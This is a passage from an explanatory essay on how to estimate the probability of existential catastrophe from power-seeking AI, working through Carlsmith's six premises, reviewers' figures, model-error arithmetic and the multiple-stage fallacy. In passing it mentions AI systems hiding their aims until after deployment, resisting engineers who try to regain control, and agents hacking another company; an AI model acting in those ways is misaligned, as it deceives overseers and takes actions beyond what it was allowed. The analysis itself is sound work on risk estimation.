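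A person can also give a low probability because the outcome is uncertain. Alexander thinks the economist Tyler Cowen did this. Cowen wrote that nobody foresaw what fire or the printing press would lead to, that extinction from AI is a distant possibility like every other imaginable future, and that we should go ahead. Alexander calls this the Safe Uncertainty Fallacy: we have no idea what will happen, therefore it'll be fine.

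Alexander tests the more charitable readings by imagining an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching Earth. The aliens might want to kill everyone, but they might also want to study us, buy uranium, convert us to their religion or do any of a hundred other things. It would be absurd to conclude that the danger is 1%, since nothing makes these possibilities equally likely. It would be just as odd to say the danger is zero until somebody proves otherwise. He compares that to doctors saying in early 2020 that there was no evidence the new coronavirus spread between people, when nobody had yet studied the question.

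Cowen makes a better argument, which Alexander quotes but barely answers. Destruction is easier to describe than a future in which many things work out together, so people may become more pessimistic the longer they discuss the future. This is a good reason to distrust one's own growing alarm from such discussions, but it doesn't establish what probability to give. Alexander complains that "distant possibility" could mean 33% or 1%.

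His own advice is to say 50% when you know nothing about a question, such as whether bloxors are greeblic when you have never heard of either. But 50% depends on treating the question as having two possible answers, and you can just as well split premise 3 into three or four. So ignorance alone doesn't support 50% any more than it supports 2%.

### Declining to give a precise number

Perhaps the reader shouldn't give a single number at all. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody has a sound basis for one, at least for the risk of extinction from AI. They contrast this with the risk from asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them calculate how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture. With AI, we have no set of similar past events and no theory that would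 let anyone calculate the answer. An estimate therefore rests on the forecaster's judgement, which other people might trust if the forecaster had a good record.

They also show that a forecasting record can reveal little about small probabilities. Suppose one forecaster always gives the true probability of an event, and a second does the same but never goes below 1%. The first is better by construction, but to have a 95% chance of seeing this in their scores, we would need on the order of a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and a trillion under another. So we can't use even an excellent record at everyday forecasting to decide whether to believe someone who says 1% or someone who says one in a million.

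This counts against the reader's 2% as much as against Hubinger's 10%. Narayanan and Kapoor lean towards lower numbers, and they think restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and would probably increase the risk. Someone who read their essay asked how they can be confident that restrictions aren't needed if nobody can estimate the risk. They answered, in part, that anyone who wants to limit other people's freedom has to justify the estimate behind the limit. Price puts the burden on those who dismiss the risk, because wrongly ignoring a real catastrophe would do far more harm than a false alarm. This disagreement is about what governments may do on poor evidence, and settling it wouldn't make premise 3 any more or less likely.

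Philosophers and statisticians use the term "imprecise credences" for representing a person's uncertainty with a set of probabilities, often a range, instead of a single one. The reader might say "1% to 40%" for premise 3, meaning that her evidence rules out numbers beyond those limits but doesn't favour any number between them. When she learns something new, she updates every number in the range using Bayes' rule. Evidence that is four times as likely if the premise is false as if it is true would change 1% to 40% into about 0.25% to 14%. If her answer depends on whether she has just read about lightning, giving a range is more honest than saying 2%.

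Probability ranges make decisions awkward. The philosopher Adam Elga illustrated this objection with a pair of bets offered to someone whose range for a claim is 10% to 90%. The first bet wins her £15 if the claim is true and loses her £10 if it's false, and the second does the reverse. Taking both guarantees her £5. But she would expect to lose money on the first bet at 10% and on the second at 90%, so if she may refuse any bet with an expected loss somewhere in her range, she could refuse both and miss the guaranteed £5. Defenders of imprecise credences reply that she can see both bets coming and plan to accept the pair. That works in simple examples, but people rarely know all their choices about AI policy in advance.

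She also has to choose where her range begins and ends. If she tries to be completely open-minded and starts with every probability between 0% and 100%, ordinary evidence won't narrow the range, because some of those probabilities are so extreme that the evidence barely changes them. She has to exclude some at the outset, so she still has to decide whether the lower end is 1% or one in a million.

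Many people who have a range of probabilities in mind will still write down one number. As Narayanan and Kapoor note, the usual scoring rules reward these forecasters for reporting the average. Someone who thinks 0.01% and 10% are equally likely to be right would report about 5%, since the lower figure adds almost nothing to the average.

### Allowing for one's own mistakes

The same arithmetic limits how low a number can go when it rests on an argument that might be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, start from a report that puts the probability of some catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure is the probability of the catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Write X for the catastrophe and A for "the argument is sound". Then

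P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and a one in a thousand chance that the catastrophe happens if the argument is flawed. The chance that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens is then one in a million, which makes the total probability of catastrophe about a thousand times the report's figure. If the catastrophe happened, the most likely explanation would be that the report was wrong.

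Suppose the reader has an argument which, if sound, makes premise 3 0.1% likely. For example, she may reason that companies can't sell machines they don't control, so they will learn to control them first. She thinks there is a 20% chance that this argument is flawed. If she learned that it was flawed and gave it no weight, she would put the premise at 30%, based on everything else she knows. Her credence should therefore be 0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 30% = 6.08%, or about 6%, nearly all of which comes from the chance that her argument is flawed.

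The table gives her overall credence for other chances of a flaw and other fallbacks, always with an argument that yields 0.1%.

| Chance the argument is flawed | Fallback 1% | Fallback 10% | Fallback 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.11% | 0.20% | 0.40% |
| 5% | 0.15% | 0.60% | 1.6% |
| 20% | 0.28% | 2.1% | 6.1% |

A 20% chance of a flaw isn't a harsh estimate. Ord and colleagues cite a model of biomedical publishing which estimates that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all of them received the scrutiny given to the top tier, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They also cite a check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* that found errors in about 11% of the statistical results, mostly from rounding and copying. Specialists made these errors in their own fields, and a layperson arguing about neural networks is probably less reliable.

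The fallback is harder to choose, and the result depends on it. A sceptic can object that a 30% fallback assumes what is in dispute, and that without her argument the premise would still be only 1% likely. Her credence would then be 0.28%, so the formula would hardly weaken her position. But she needs a reason for that 1% other than the argument she has just supposed to be worthless. She has such a reason for a lottery ticket, because she still knows how many combinations there are. This is why we can be confident in a probability of one in 10 million for a lottery ticket but not for premise 3.

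The formula also applies to Chau's coins. The figure of one in a trillion is correct for fair coins. But if there is a 1% chance that somebody has supplied two-headed coins, the chance that all 40 land heads is just over 1%.

Ord and colleagues agree that, in general, doubt about an argument can lower a probability as easily as raise it. But when an argument yields almost zero, nearly any fallback is higher, so doubt raises the probability. Doubt lowers it when the argument yields almost 100%. If an argument gave premise 3 a probability of 99%, the same 20% chance of a flaw and the same 30% fallback would leave a credence of 85%. Sempere similarly distinguishes the probability a model gives from the one a person holds all things considered, and suspects that some of the most worried people don't adjust from the first to the second. He thinks a 70% or 80% chance of catastrophe within our lifetimes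 is probably incorrect, and his own figure is around 10%.

A reader can justify a lower probability with further arguments if they are independent. If two independent arguments each have a 20% chance of a flaw, the chance that both are flawed is 4%, and the reader's 6% drops to at most about 1.3%. Two arguments from the same article, or from two writers who read each other, don't count as independent. If her original 2% already allowed for the possibility that she was wrong, she shouldn't raise it, because that would make the same correction twice.

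Ord and colleagues argue that this formula doesn't forbid everything, even though an argument that it's safe to drop a pencil might be flawed. Their reason is that without any plausible mechanism, not dropping the pencil is just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel out. For premise 3, people have at least proposed mechanisms, such as a system that hides its aims until after deployment.

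### The space shuttle

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. In an appendix to the official inquiry, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, the physicist Richard Feynman compared estimates of how often a flight would end in such a loss. NASA managers said about 1 in 100,000, while working engineers said about 1 in 100. Feynman noted that the managers' figure implied NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

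A layperson could have seen that this estimate was too low without knowing anything about rocket seals. Of nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 24. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature designs, and that special care might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but not to 1 in 1,000. Each shuttle used two such rockets, which about doubled the risk. NASA officials objected that the earlier rockets carried no people, and that for a crewed vehicle the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

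If an outsider had given the managers' reasoning a 90% chance of being right, and assumed a risk of 1 in 50 if it was wrong, her estimate would have been about 1 in 500, two hundred times their 1 in 100,000. The shuttle flew 135 missions, and two ended in the loss of the vehicle and crew.

The managers also misread the record of earlier flights. Hot gas had eroded the rubber O-rings that sealed the booster joints on several missions, and because those shuttles came home, officials took the erosion to be acceptable. On one flight the erosion had gone a third of the way to the depth at which a test ring failed, and officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that the designers had expected no erosion, so any erosion was a sign that something was wrong. An incident such as the OpenAI agents' hack of another company in 2026 looks more like a similar warning sign than a success.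 Such incidents weaken the argument, which people sometimes make, that the next generation of AI models will be safe enough because each earlier one was.

Engineers also disagreed with one another, so the shuttle case does not simply show that engineers are right and managers wrong. For the shuttle's main engines, engineers at the manufacturer, Rocketdyne, estimated 1 in 10,000, engineers at NASA's Marshall centre 1 in 300, and an independent consultant 1 or 2 in 100. The outsider's advantage was the record of past rockets, and premise 3 has no record as closely relevant.

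### The particle collider

In 2008 some people feared that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN, would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Most laypeople who thought about it were confident that it wouldn't. Few of them could have checked the physics, so they relied on physicists who had.

The physicists' best-known argument is easy to follow. Particles from space have been striking the Moon and the stars for billions of years, often with more energy than any collider can produce, and both are still there. The details are harder, because a black hole made by a cosmic ray would probably shoot straight through the Earth, while one made in a collider could be slow enough to stay. The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano therefore made three arguments in a 2008 analysis. Several theories imply that such black holes would evaporate at once. If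 they didn't, they should keep an electric charge, which would let matter stop the ones that cosmic rays would already have produced. And if they were both stable and neutral, they would either take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it, or would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

Giddings and Mangano gave no probability. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a paper on how courts should handle such cases, Mangano later spoke of less than 10⁻⁴⁰, a decimal point followed by 39 zeros and a 1. The chance that a number like that rests on a mistake is far greater than the number itself. For an earlier American collider, at Brookhaven, a key study behind the safety report put the risk from one kind of accident below 2 in a billion per year, after about 30 steps of reasoning. Ord and colleagues calculate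 that if each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have a 0.3% chance of a flaw. The collider had been running for five years when two researchers, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom, pointed out a gap in the argument. The Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, because we couldn't have observed anything else. With the gap repaired, the estimate fell to below one in a trillion per year, so a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion.

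A layperson had no good basis for a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰, but she could reasonably have given a very low one. If she allowed a 1 in 10,000 chance that the whole case for safety failed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster if it did, she would have reached 1 in 10 million. Ord and colleagues would have questioned the second figure, which they thought nobody had properly justified, and they wanted more work done before anyone treated the question as closed. She could at least have pointed out that physicists had examined the danger in public, and that if one of their arguments failed, others might still hold. A reader who wants to be equally relaxed about premise 3 can't support a similar number this way, because no comparable body of work shows that advanced AI systems will be easy to align.

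### Thorstad's 0.1%

When Thorstad reviewed Carlsmith's report, he gave premise 3 a probability of 0.1%. This was one of several low probabilities in his review, which together gave an overall probability of 0.00002%. He asked for a clearer account of what counts as planning and how much strategic awareness the argument needs, and for a more positive case for instrumental convergence.

He later explained this last objection by separating two claims. The first is that an agent could better achieve its goals if it had more power, which he considers nearly trivial because it is true of toddlers and toads. The second is that the agent will actually try to take power from humanity, which doesn't follow from the first. Premise 3 needs something like the second claim. If capable systems mostly have no tendency to seek power, building ones that don't seek it should be easy, and the premise is false.

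Thorstad (2024) argued in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that a set of mathematical results meant to formalize the case for power-seeking doesn't establish it. In his 2026 paper, he reviewed the leading defences of instrumental convergence and concluded that none supports a version strong enough for the argument. Carlsmith had replied to earlier criticism by saying that the idea fits how people behave, since they often take power when it's easy to get, and that human power-seeking is dangerous enough when nothing checks it. He also conceded that this was one of the weakest parts of his report.

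If Thorstad is right that nobody has made a good case for the stronger claim, a reader who believed premise 3 because of that case should lower her probability, perhaps by a lot. But a probability of 0.1% means 99.9% confidence that the premise is false, and a flaw in the argument for a claim is not the same as evidence against it. Thorstad could answer that an attempt to disempower humanity is such a bold prediction that its probability should start very low and stay there until somebody supports it. This is the argument from specificity again, and it works better against the later premises than against premise 3, which also covers much smaller kinds of power-seeking, such as resisting engineers who try to regain control of an electrical grid.

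His number also leaves very little room for error. Even if premise 3 would be impossible were his reasoning sound, he can allow at most a 1 in 400 chance that the reasoning is wrong if he would then give the premise Carlsmith's 40%. If he would then give it 5%, he can allow at most a 1 in 50 chance. Few philosophical arguments are that secure. Ben Garfinkel, another reviewer who doubted instrumental convergence as Carlsmith had stated it, gave premise 3 a probability of 15%.

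A layperson who finds Thorstad's distinction persuasive has a better reason to give premise 3 a low probability than a feeling that it is far-fetched. Say she would give it 1% if he is right and 20% if he is wrong. If she is 80% sure he is right, her overall probability should be 4.8%. To keep her original 2%, she would have to be about 95% sure.

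## How errors in single premises change the combined estimate

If the reader raises her probability for premise 3 from 2% to 4.8% because she might be wrong about Thorstad's distinction, her estimate for the whole chain also grows by a factor of 2.4, from 0.26% to 0.62%. Because the estimate is a product, multiplying the probability of any premise by some factor changes the estimate by the same factor. Halving the probability of premise 6 therefore lowers the estimate as much as halving that of premise 3, though people argue far more about premise 3.

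Errors on several premises multiply. If a person's probability for each of n premises is b times the correct value, her combined estimate is bⁿ times the correct value. With six premises, if each probability is nine-tenths of the correct value, her combined estimate is 0.9⁶ = 0.53 times what it should be, or little more than half. If each probability is half the correct value, her combined estimate is 0.5⁶, or 1/64, of what it should be.

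Suppose someone is a bit more sceptical than Carlsmith about premises 3, 4 and 5 (the difficulty of alignment, high-impact failures and the disempowerment of humanity) and halves his probabilities for them, to 20%, 32.5% and 20%. None of these looks extreme, but the combined estimate falls from 5.1% to 0.64%.

A more worried person has less room to raise the estimate, because no premise can go above 100%. If she gives all three premises 100%, the chain estimate is still only 49%, the product of the other three premises (65%, 80% and 95%). That is 9.6 times the original estimate. A sceptic can lower the estimate by the same factor just by reducing premise 3 from 40% to 4.2%, and she can reduce that premise further, to 0.1% or one in a million.

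These effects are easy to miss because people tend to compare probabilities by subtracting. Lowering premise 6 by ten percentage points, from 95% to 85%, reduces the chain estimate by about a tenth, while lowering premise 5 by the same amount, from 40% to 30%, reduces it by a quarter.

### Where the reviewers disagreed

Open Philanthropy asked people to review Carlsmith's report and give their own probabilities. The table shows the probabilities from Carlsmith and the ten reviewers who agreed to be named. Reviewers didn't have to get their overall estimate by multiplying their premise probabilities, so the table gives both the product and the estimate they stated.

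| Reviewer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Product | Stated estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% | 0.00002% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| David Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | none | 1.7% | 2% |
| Christian Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
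| Joe Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5.1% | 5% |
| Neel Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% | 9% |
| Ben Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 11% | 12% |
| Eli Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% | 30% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 44% | 65% |
| Nate Soares | 85% | regrouped | regrouped | regrouped | regrouped | regrouped | 77% | above 77% |

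Soares gave 85% to premise 1, 95% to a version of premise 3 that assumes only premise 1, and 95% to existential catastrophe if both are true. Kokotajlo's stated estimate is well above the product of his premise probabilities, and he was among the reviewers who suspected that splitting an argument into many stages biases the answer.

The highest estimate is about 3.5 million times the lowest, and two of Thorstad's numbers account for most of that gap. Carlsmith gave premises 3 and 5 a probability of 40% each, while Thorstad gave them 0.1% and 0.5%. These differences are factors of 400 and 80, which multiply to 32,000. If Thorstad had used Carlsmith's numbers for just these two premises, his estimate would be about 0.7%, higher than Garfinkel's or Aschenbrenner's. Thorstad is slightly more worried than Carlsmith on premises 1 and 6, but not by enough to offset the other two.

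Garfinkel's total was also far below Carlsmith's, by a factor of 13, though he gave no premise less than 15%. He agreed with Carlsmith about premise 2 and was lower on the other five by factors between 1.3 and 2.7. A critic who wanted to change Thorstad's mind about the total would know which two premises to discuss, but persuading Garfinkel to adopt Carlsmith's number for any one premise would raise his estimate from 0.4% to about 1.1% at most.

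Two people can also reach the same combined estimate for opposite reasons. Wallace's 2% depends on the 10% he gave premise 1, that it will be possible to build the relevant systems by 2070. He was more worried than Carlsmith on premises 4 and 5. An anonymous reviewer, a software engineer on an AI research team, also said 2%, but gave premise 1 a probability of 90% and premise 4, on high-impact failures, only 10%. All these numbers date from 2023 or earlier, and the case for premise 1 has become stronger since. If both reviewers now gave it 95% and changed nothing else, Wallace's product would rise to 16%, and the engineer's from 2.3% to 2.4%. Wallace might well change other probabilities, because he suspected that building such systems would require learning a lot about how to control their goals.

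The spread in the totals doesn't follow technical background. Thorstad, Wallace, Tarsney and Levinstein are all academic philosophers, and their estimates run from 0.00002% to 12%. Soares and Nanda work on AI safety, and they gave above 77% and 9%, respectively. The software engineer said 2%, and another anonymous reviewer, an academic computer scientist, said less than 0.001%.

On premise 3 alone, people with technical backgrounds tended to give higher estimates. Nanda, Soares and the engineer gave it (or Soares's version of it) between 70% and 95%, while the four philosophers gave it between 0.1% and 65%. But Kokotajlo, who also trained in philosophy, gave it 75%, and the computer scientist gave it no number. People who think alignment is hard are also more likely to work on it, and a group this small can't show whether technical knowledge leads to a higher estimate or the worry came first.

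Some very small numbers may be mistakes. The computer scientist gave premise 6 far less than 0.1%, but may have misread it, according to a note in the summary. An error like that would hardly show in an average of the six numbers, but when they are multiplied it can outweigh the reviewer's other five estimates.

### Errors with a common cause

So far each premise has had a single probability, but a layperson usually has a range in mind. She can use the middle of each range and let the errors cancel out if they are independent of one another. For example, if the right probability for premise 3 is equally likely to be 20% or 60%, and nothing else changes, the chain estimate is equally likely to be 2.6% or 7.7%, and the average is still 5.1%.

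Multiplying separate estimates for each premise stops working when the errors in them have a common cause, such as not knowing much about machine learning. Suppose a reader can't tell whether the worried researchers or the sceptics understand the subject better, and gives each side a 50% chance of being right. Each of the six premises should get 90% if the worried side is right and 10% if the sceptics are. Her average for each premise is 50%, and multiplying six of those gives 1.6%. But the probability that all six are true is 0.9⁶, or 53%, if the worried side is right, and one in a million if the sceptics are. She should give the average of those two, which is 27%. She would also get 27% by multiplying if she raised the probability of each later premise on the assumption that the earlier ones were true.

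For two premises, the general rule is

average of X × Y = (average of X) × (average of Y) + covariance of X and Y,

where X and Y are the probabilities she would give the premises if she knew more. The covariance is a measure of how far X and Y tend to be high or low together. It is zero if they are unrelated. With two premises like the ones in the example, the product of the averages is 25%, the covariance is 16%, and the right answer is 41%. The gap gets wider with each premise that depends on the same unknown.

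Carlsmith's chain is less extreme, since premise 6 involves little machine learning and premise 2 only some. But suppose his numbers for premises 3, 4 and 5 are averages of two equally likely possibilities. In one, these systems are fairly easy to control and the premises deserve 10%, 35% and 10%. In the other, they are hard to control and the premises deserve 70%, 95% and 70%. The averages are still his 40%, 65% and 40%, but the chain estimate is now 11.6% instead of 5.1%.

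A common cause can also push two premises in opposite directions. If alignment is obviously hard, companies may be more careful about what they release, so premise 4 would be less likely when premise 3 is more likely. If premise 3 deserves 10% when premise 4 deserves 95%, and 70% when premise 4 deserves 35%, the averages are still close to Carlsmith's (40% and 65%), but the chain estimate drops to 3.4%. General ignorance of machine learning probably pushes most of a layperson's estimates in the same direction, but it is harder to say whether the facts themselves push the premises' probabilities in the same direction.

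Averages across a group of people can mislead in a related way. In *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Carlsmith (2023) reports that the forecasting company Good Judgment asked a group of superforecasters how likely each of his premises was. Their median answers were 80%, 90%, 58%, 25%, 5% and 40%, which multiply to about 0.2%. Their median for the whole argument was 1%, five times as high.

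The product of a group's median estimates for each premise can differ from its median overall estimate even if nobody made a mistake. If one forecaster gives two premises 10% and 90%, another gives 90% and 10%, and a third gives 10% and 10%, the median for each premise is 10%, so the product of the medians is 1%. But the forecasters' own products are 9%, 9% and 1%, with a median of 9%. With other numbers, the product of the medians can be the higher of the two. It may combine answers that no single forecaster gave together, so it isn't a good summary of what the group thinks. The superforecasters may also have judged the whole argument directly, without multiplying.

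Their medians for premises 1 to 3 together come to 42%, compared with 21% for Carlsmith's estimates. For premises 4 to 6, their combined estimate is about 50 times lower than his. Part of that gap comes from their 40% for premise 6. Carlsmith says he is less inclined to defer to them on that premise because it is mostly an ethical question.

He also had to correct some of the data. The spreadsheet listed one forecaster at 0.01% on several questions, although the written review gave figures like "less than 0.5%". If the forecaster meant 0.4%, each 0.01% entry lowers the product by a factor of 40.

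### "Dissolving AI Risk"

In 2022 a health economist writing as Froolow argued that people who worry about AI had made the opposite mistake about this kind of uncertainty. Froolow entered the essay, "Dissolving AI Risk", in a competition run by the Future Fund, a grant-maker that put the chance of such a catastrophe at 15% if advanced AI is built. Froolow estimated 1.6%, and concluded that the risk is more likely than not below 3%.

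Froolow surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. They answered a version of Carlsmith's premises that assumed that advanced AI would be invented and set no deadline. Froolow then generated 5,000 synthetic estimates, each made by picking one person's answer at random for each question and multiplying the answers together.

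The method comes from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on why we see no aliens. Multiplying plausible averages for factors such as the number of habitable planets suggests that the galaxy should be full of civilisations. But if one of the factors might be extremely small, the average number of civilisations can be large even when there is a good chance that ours is the only one.

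In Froolow's results, about half of the synthetic estimates were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or higher. A single low answer is enough to produce a low estimate. Six answers of 60% multiply to 4.7%. If one of them is 10% instead, the result is 0.8%, and no other single answer can make up for it, because that answer would have to be 360%.

The headline figure of 1.6% is a geometric mean of odds. To calculate it, you convert every estimate to log-odds, take the ordinary average, and convert the result back to a probability. This gives very low estimates much more influence than an ordinary average does. For example, the ordinary average of 1% and 50% is 25.5%, while the geometric mean of their odds corresponds to about 9%. The ordinary average of Froolow's 5,000 estimates was 9.65%, six times the headline figure.

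Readers objected that a probability of a probability reduces to a single probability. If you think there is a 40% chance that a candidate has a 70% chance of winning, and a 60% chance that she has a 45% chance, then you think she has a 55% chance overall (0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 45%). One reader applied this to Froolow's results, in which the risk was above 35% in 7.6% of the simulated worlds. These worlds alone contribute at least 7.6% × 35% = 2.7% to the total risk, so the total can't be 1.6%.

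A bet shows why the ordinary average is the right one here. Suppose you win if two coins both land heads. The first coin is fair. The second lands heads either 2% or 98% of the time, and you don't know which. Your chance of winning is either 1% or 49%, and with no reason to favour either, you should estimate it at 25%. If you would gain £80 by winning and lose £20 otherwise, the bet is worth taking, since you would gain £5 on average. The geometric mean of the odds gives 9%, so a person who used it would turn the bet down.

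There are respectable arguments for using the geometric mean to combine several people's forecasts of the same event. Froolow relied on those arguments, though only as a weak preference. But the synthetic estimates aren't anyone's forecasts, since each one may combine answers from six different people.

Another objection concerned that mixing. Suppose one person gives every premise 10% and another gives every premise 99%. Multiplying each person's answers gives one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. If you shuffle their answers as Froolow did, the average falls to 2.6%, because nearly every synthetic estimate contains at least one 10% answer. Shuffling ignores the fact that one person is consistently optimistic and the other consistently pessimistic.

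Froolow called this the strongest argument against the essay and checked how much it mattered. The correlations between people's answers were mostly modest, but when Froolow multiplied each person's own six answers, the ordinary average was 17.3% instead of 9.65%. Even modest correlations can therefore nearly double the average of a chain estimate. The geometric mean of the odds rose less, from 1.6% to 2.3%. Froolow didn't think the difference was obviously small enough to ignore, but guessed that it wouldn't be fatal to an argument about orders of magnitude.

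A few extreme answers also had a lot of influence. Leaving out the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question, as a reader suggested, raised the geometric mean to about 7%.

Froolow's claim that most worlds are low-risk is harder to assess, because it treats a spread of opinions as a spread of possible worlds. One reader imagined two respondents who both answer 50%. The first believes that our survival depends on something like a coin toss. The second believes that alignment is either very easy or nearly impossible, but can't tell which. The survey records the same number for both. Half the synthetic estimates are below 3%, but this doesn't show a 50% chance that the true risk is below 3%.

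Froolow is right, though, that one average can hide a difference that matters. In an example from the discussion, you learn that houses in your neighbourhood have about a 10% chance of catching fire each year. A builder then tells you that the chance is 50% for houses wired by an electrician called Smith and 1% for the rest. Until you find out who wired your house, your estimate should stay at around 10%. But finding out is now useful, because you could then either replace the wiring or stop worrying. If the risk from AI depends in a similar way on how hard alignment is, research that reveals the difficulty could be very valuable. A layperson estimating the probability of the catastrophe should still use the average.

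### A check to do by hand

A reader can use a calculator to find out which of her numbers most affect the combined estimate. For each premise, she writes down her best guess and the lowest and highest probabilities she could take seriously. She multiplies the best guesses together. Then she changes one premise at a time to its low number and then its high one, keeping the others at her best guesses. To get each new result, she can multiply the original product by the new number and divide by the old one.

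The table does this for a reader who gives premise 3 a probability of 2% and otherwise agrees with Carlsmith, so her starting estimate is 0.26%. Her range for premise 3 runs from 1 in 10,000, a number she might have written after reading about lightning, to Carlsmith's 40%. The ranges for the other premises are only examples.

| Premise | Low | Best guess | High | Chain at low | Chain at high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
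| 1. Possible to build by 2070 | 50% | 65% | 95% | 0.20% | 0.38% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 60% | 80% | 95% | 0.19% | 0.31% |
| 3. Alignment is much harder | 0.01% | 2% | 40% | 0.0013% | 5.1% |
| 4. High-impact failures | 30% | 65% | 90% | 0.12% | 0.36% |
| 5. Humanity loses power | 10% | 40% | 80% | 0.06% | 0.51% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 70% | 95% | 100% | 0.19% | 0.27% |

Her range for premise 3 changes the combined estimate by a factor of 4,000. Premise 5 is the next most important, with a factor of 8, and premise 6 makes almost no difference. If she has time to read about AI risk, she should spend it on premise 3. Her 2% also limits the combined estimate, because a product of probabilities can't be larger than the smallest of them. Even with all the other premises at their highest, her estimate would be only 1.3%.

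Changing one premise at a time misses errors with a common cause, so she should also try changing several together. She can write two columns of probabilities, one assuming the worried researchers are right about machine learning and one assuming the sceptics are. Suppose she writes 60%, 85% and 60% for premises 3, 4 and 5 in the first column and 1%, 40% and 20% in the second, and keeps Carlsmith's numbers for the rest. The probabilities in the first column multiply to 15%, and those in the second to 0.04%.

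She then has to decide how likely the worried researchers are to be right. If she says 10%, her estimate is 10% of 15% plus 90% of 0.04%, or about 1.5%. She should multiply down each column before averaging, because averaging the premises first gives 6.9%, 44.5% and 24%, and a chain estimate of only 0.36%.

Nearly all of the 1.5% comes from the worried column. If she gave the worried researchers a 20% chance of being right instead of 10%, her estimate would double, while doubling her 1% for premise 3 in the sceptical column would barely change it. So the most important number to get right is now how much she trusts each group of researchers, rather than her own guess about premise 3.

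## Conditioning mistakes and missing routes: the multiple-stage fallacy

The reader with two columns of numbers would have got too low an estimate if she had averaged them before multiplying. In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Eliezer Yudkowsky describes a wider family of such mistakes, in which someone lists the stages an event has to pass through, gives each a moderate probability, multiplies them and gets a tiny number. Yudkowsky thinks people can make almost any event look unlikely this way, including events that go on to happen, and he advises against the method altogether.

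He blames three faults. People don't adjust their estimates enough when they suppose the earlier stages have happened. They avoid probabilities near 100%. They also overlook ways for the event to happen without passing through every stage.

### The forecast about Donald Trump

Yudkowsky's main example is a forecast by Nate Silver, a statistician known for predicting elections. In August 2015, Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. He listed six "stages of doom", from the early free-for-all to the party convention. Hot Air's *Donald Trump's six stages of doom* (2015) quotes his explanation that 2% is what you get if Trump has a 50% chance of surviving each stage. Six halves multiply to 1 in 64, or about 1.6%.

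By late March 2016, Trump had survived four of the six stages. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance that he would survive the other two. Prediction markets, where people bet on such outcomes, put the chance at about 75%, and he went on to win the nomination.

Unlikely things sometimes happen, so Trump's win doesn't prove that 2% was unreasonable, and Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* allows that a low number may have been fair in advance. The gap between 25% and 75% is better evidence of a mistake, but the bettors knew more than that Trump had survived four stages. They also knew how many delegates he had and which rivals had dropped out, and he could have survived the same stages in a much weaker position.

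If 75% was right for the last two stages combined and 50% was right for each of the first four, the original forecast should have been 4.7%. In a May 2016 essay excerpted in *We didn't just get unlucky* (2016), Silver wrote that 2% or 5% had been too low and that 10% or 15% would have been appropriate. To reach 10% or 15%, he would also have had to raise his estimate for each of the first four stages to between 60% and 67%.

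Silver might have caught the mistake with a simple check. There were 17 candidates, and each had to attract attention, survive scrutiny, win early states and collect delegates. Bar-Yam and Bar-Yam (2016) point out in *A lesson in the errors of statistical thinking* that the same reasoning would give each candidate about a 2% chance. Those chances add up to 34%, but they should total 100% because somebody had to win. Silver could answer that some of his stages applied only to Trump, but Trump was also leading in the polls.

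### Supposing that the earlier premises are true

Silver knew that he needed conditional probabilities, but Yudkowsky suspects that when estimating the later stages, Silver still pictured the Trump of August 2015 instead of a Trump who had already won several states. By January 2016, according to Princeton Election Consortium's *Did data journalism lose*, Trump had lasted long enough for the nomination rules to favour him.

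People in general seem to find it hard to suppose something and work out what follows. Zhao, Crupi and colleagues (*Updating*, 2012) ran three experiments in which people judged how likely one event was, either after learning that another event had happened or while only supposing that it had. In probability theory the two answers should be the same, but supposing changed people's judgments less than learning did. The experiments don't settle which answer was wrong, since people may also overreact to news.

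The reader with the two columns gave the worried researchers a 10% chance of being right about machine learning. Premise 3 has a probability of 60% if they are right and 1% if the sceptics are, so supposing that it is true multiplies the odds in favour of the worried researchers by 60. Odds of 1 to 9 become 60 to 9, which is a probability of 87%. She should then judge premise 4 as someone who mostly trusts the worried researchers.

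| Premise | Trust in the worried researchers, given the earlier premises | Her probability if she updates | Her probability if she doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Alignment is much harder | 10% | 6.9% | 6.9% |
| 4. High-impact failures | 87% | 79% | 44.5% |
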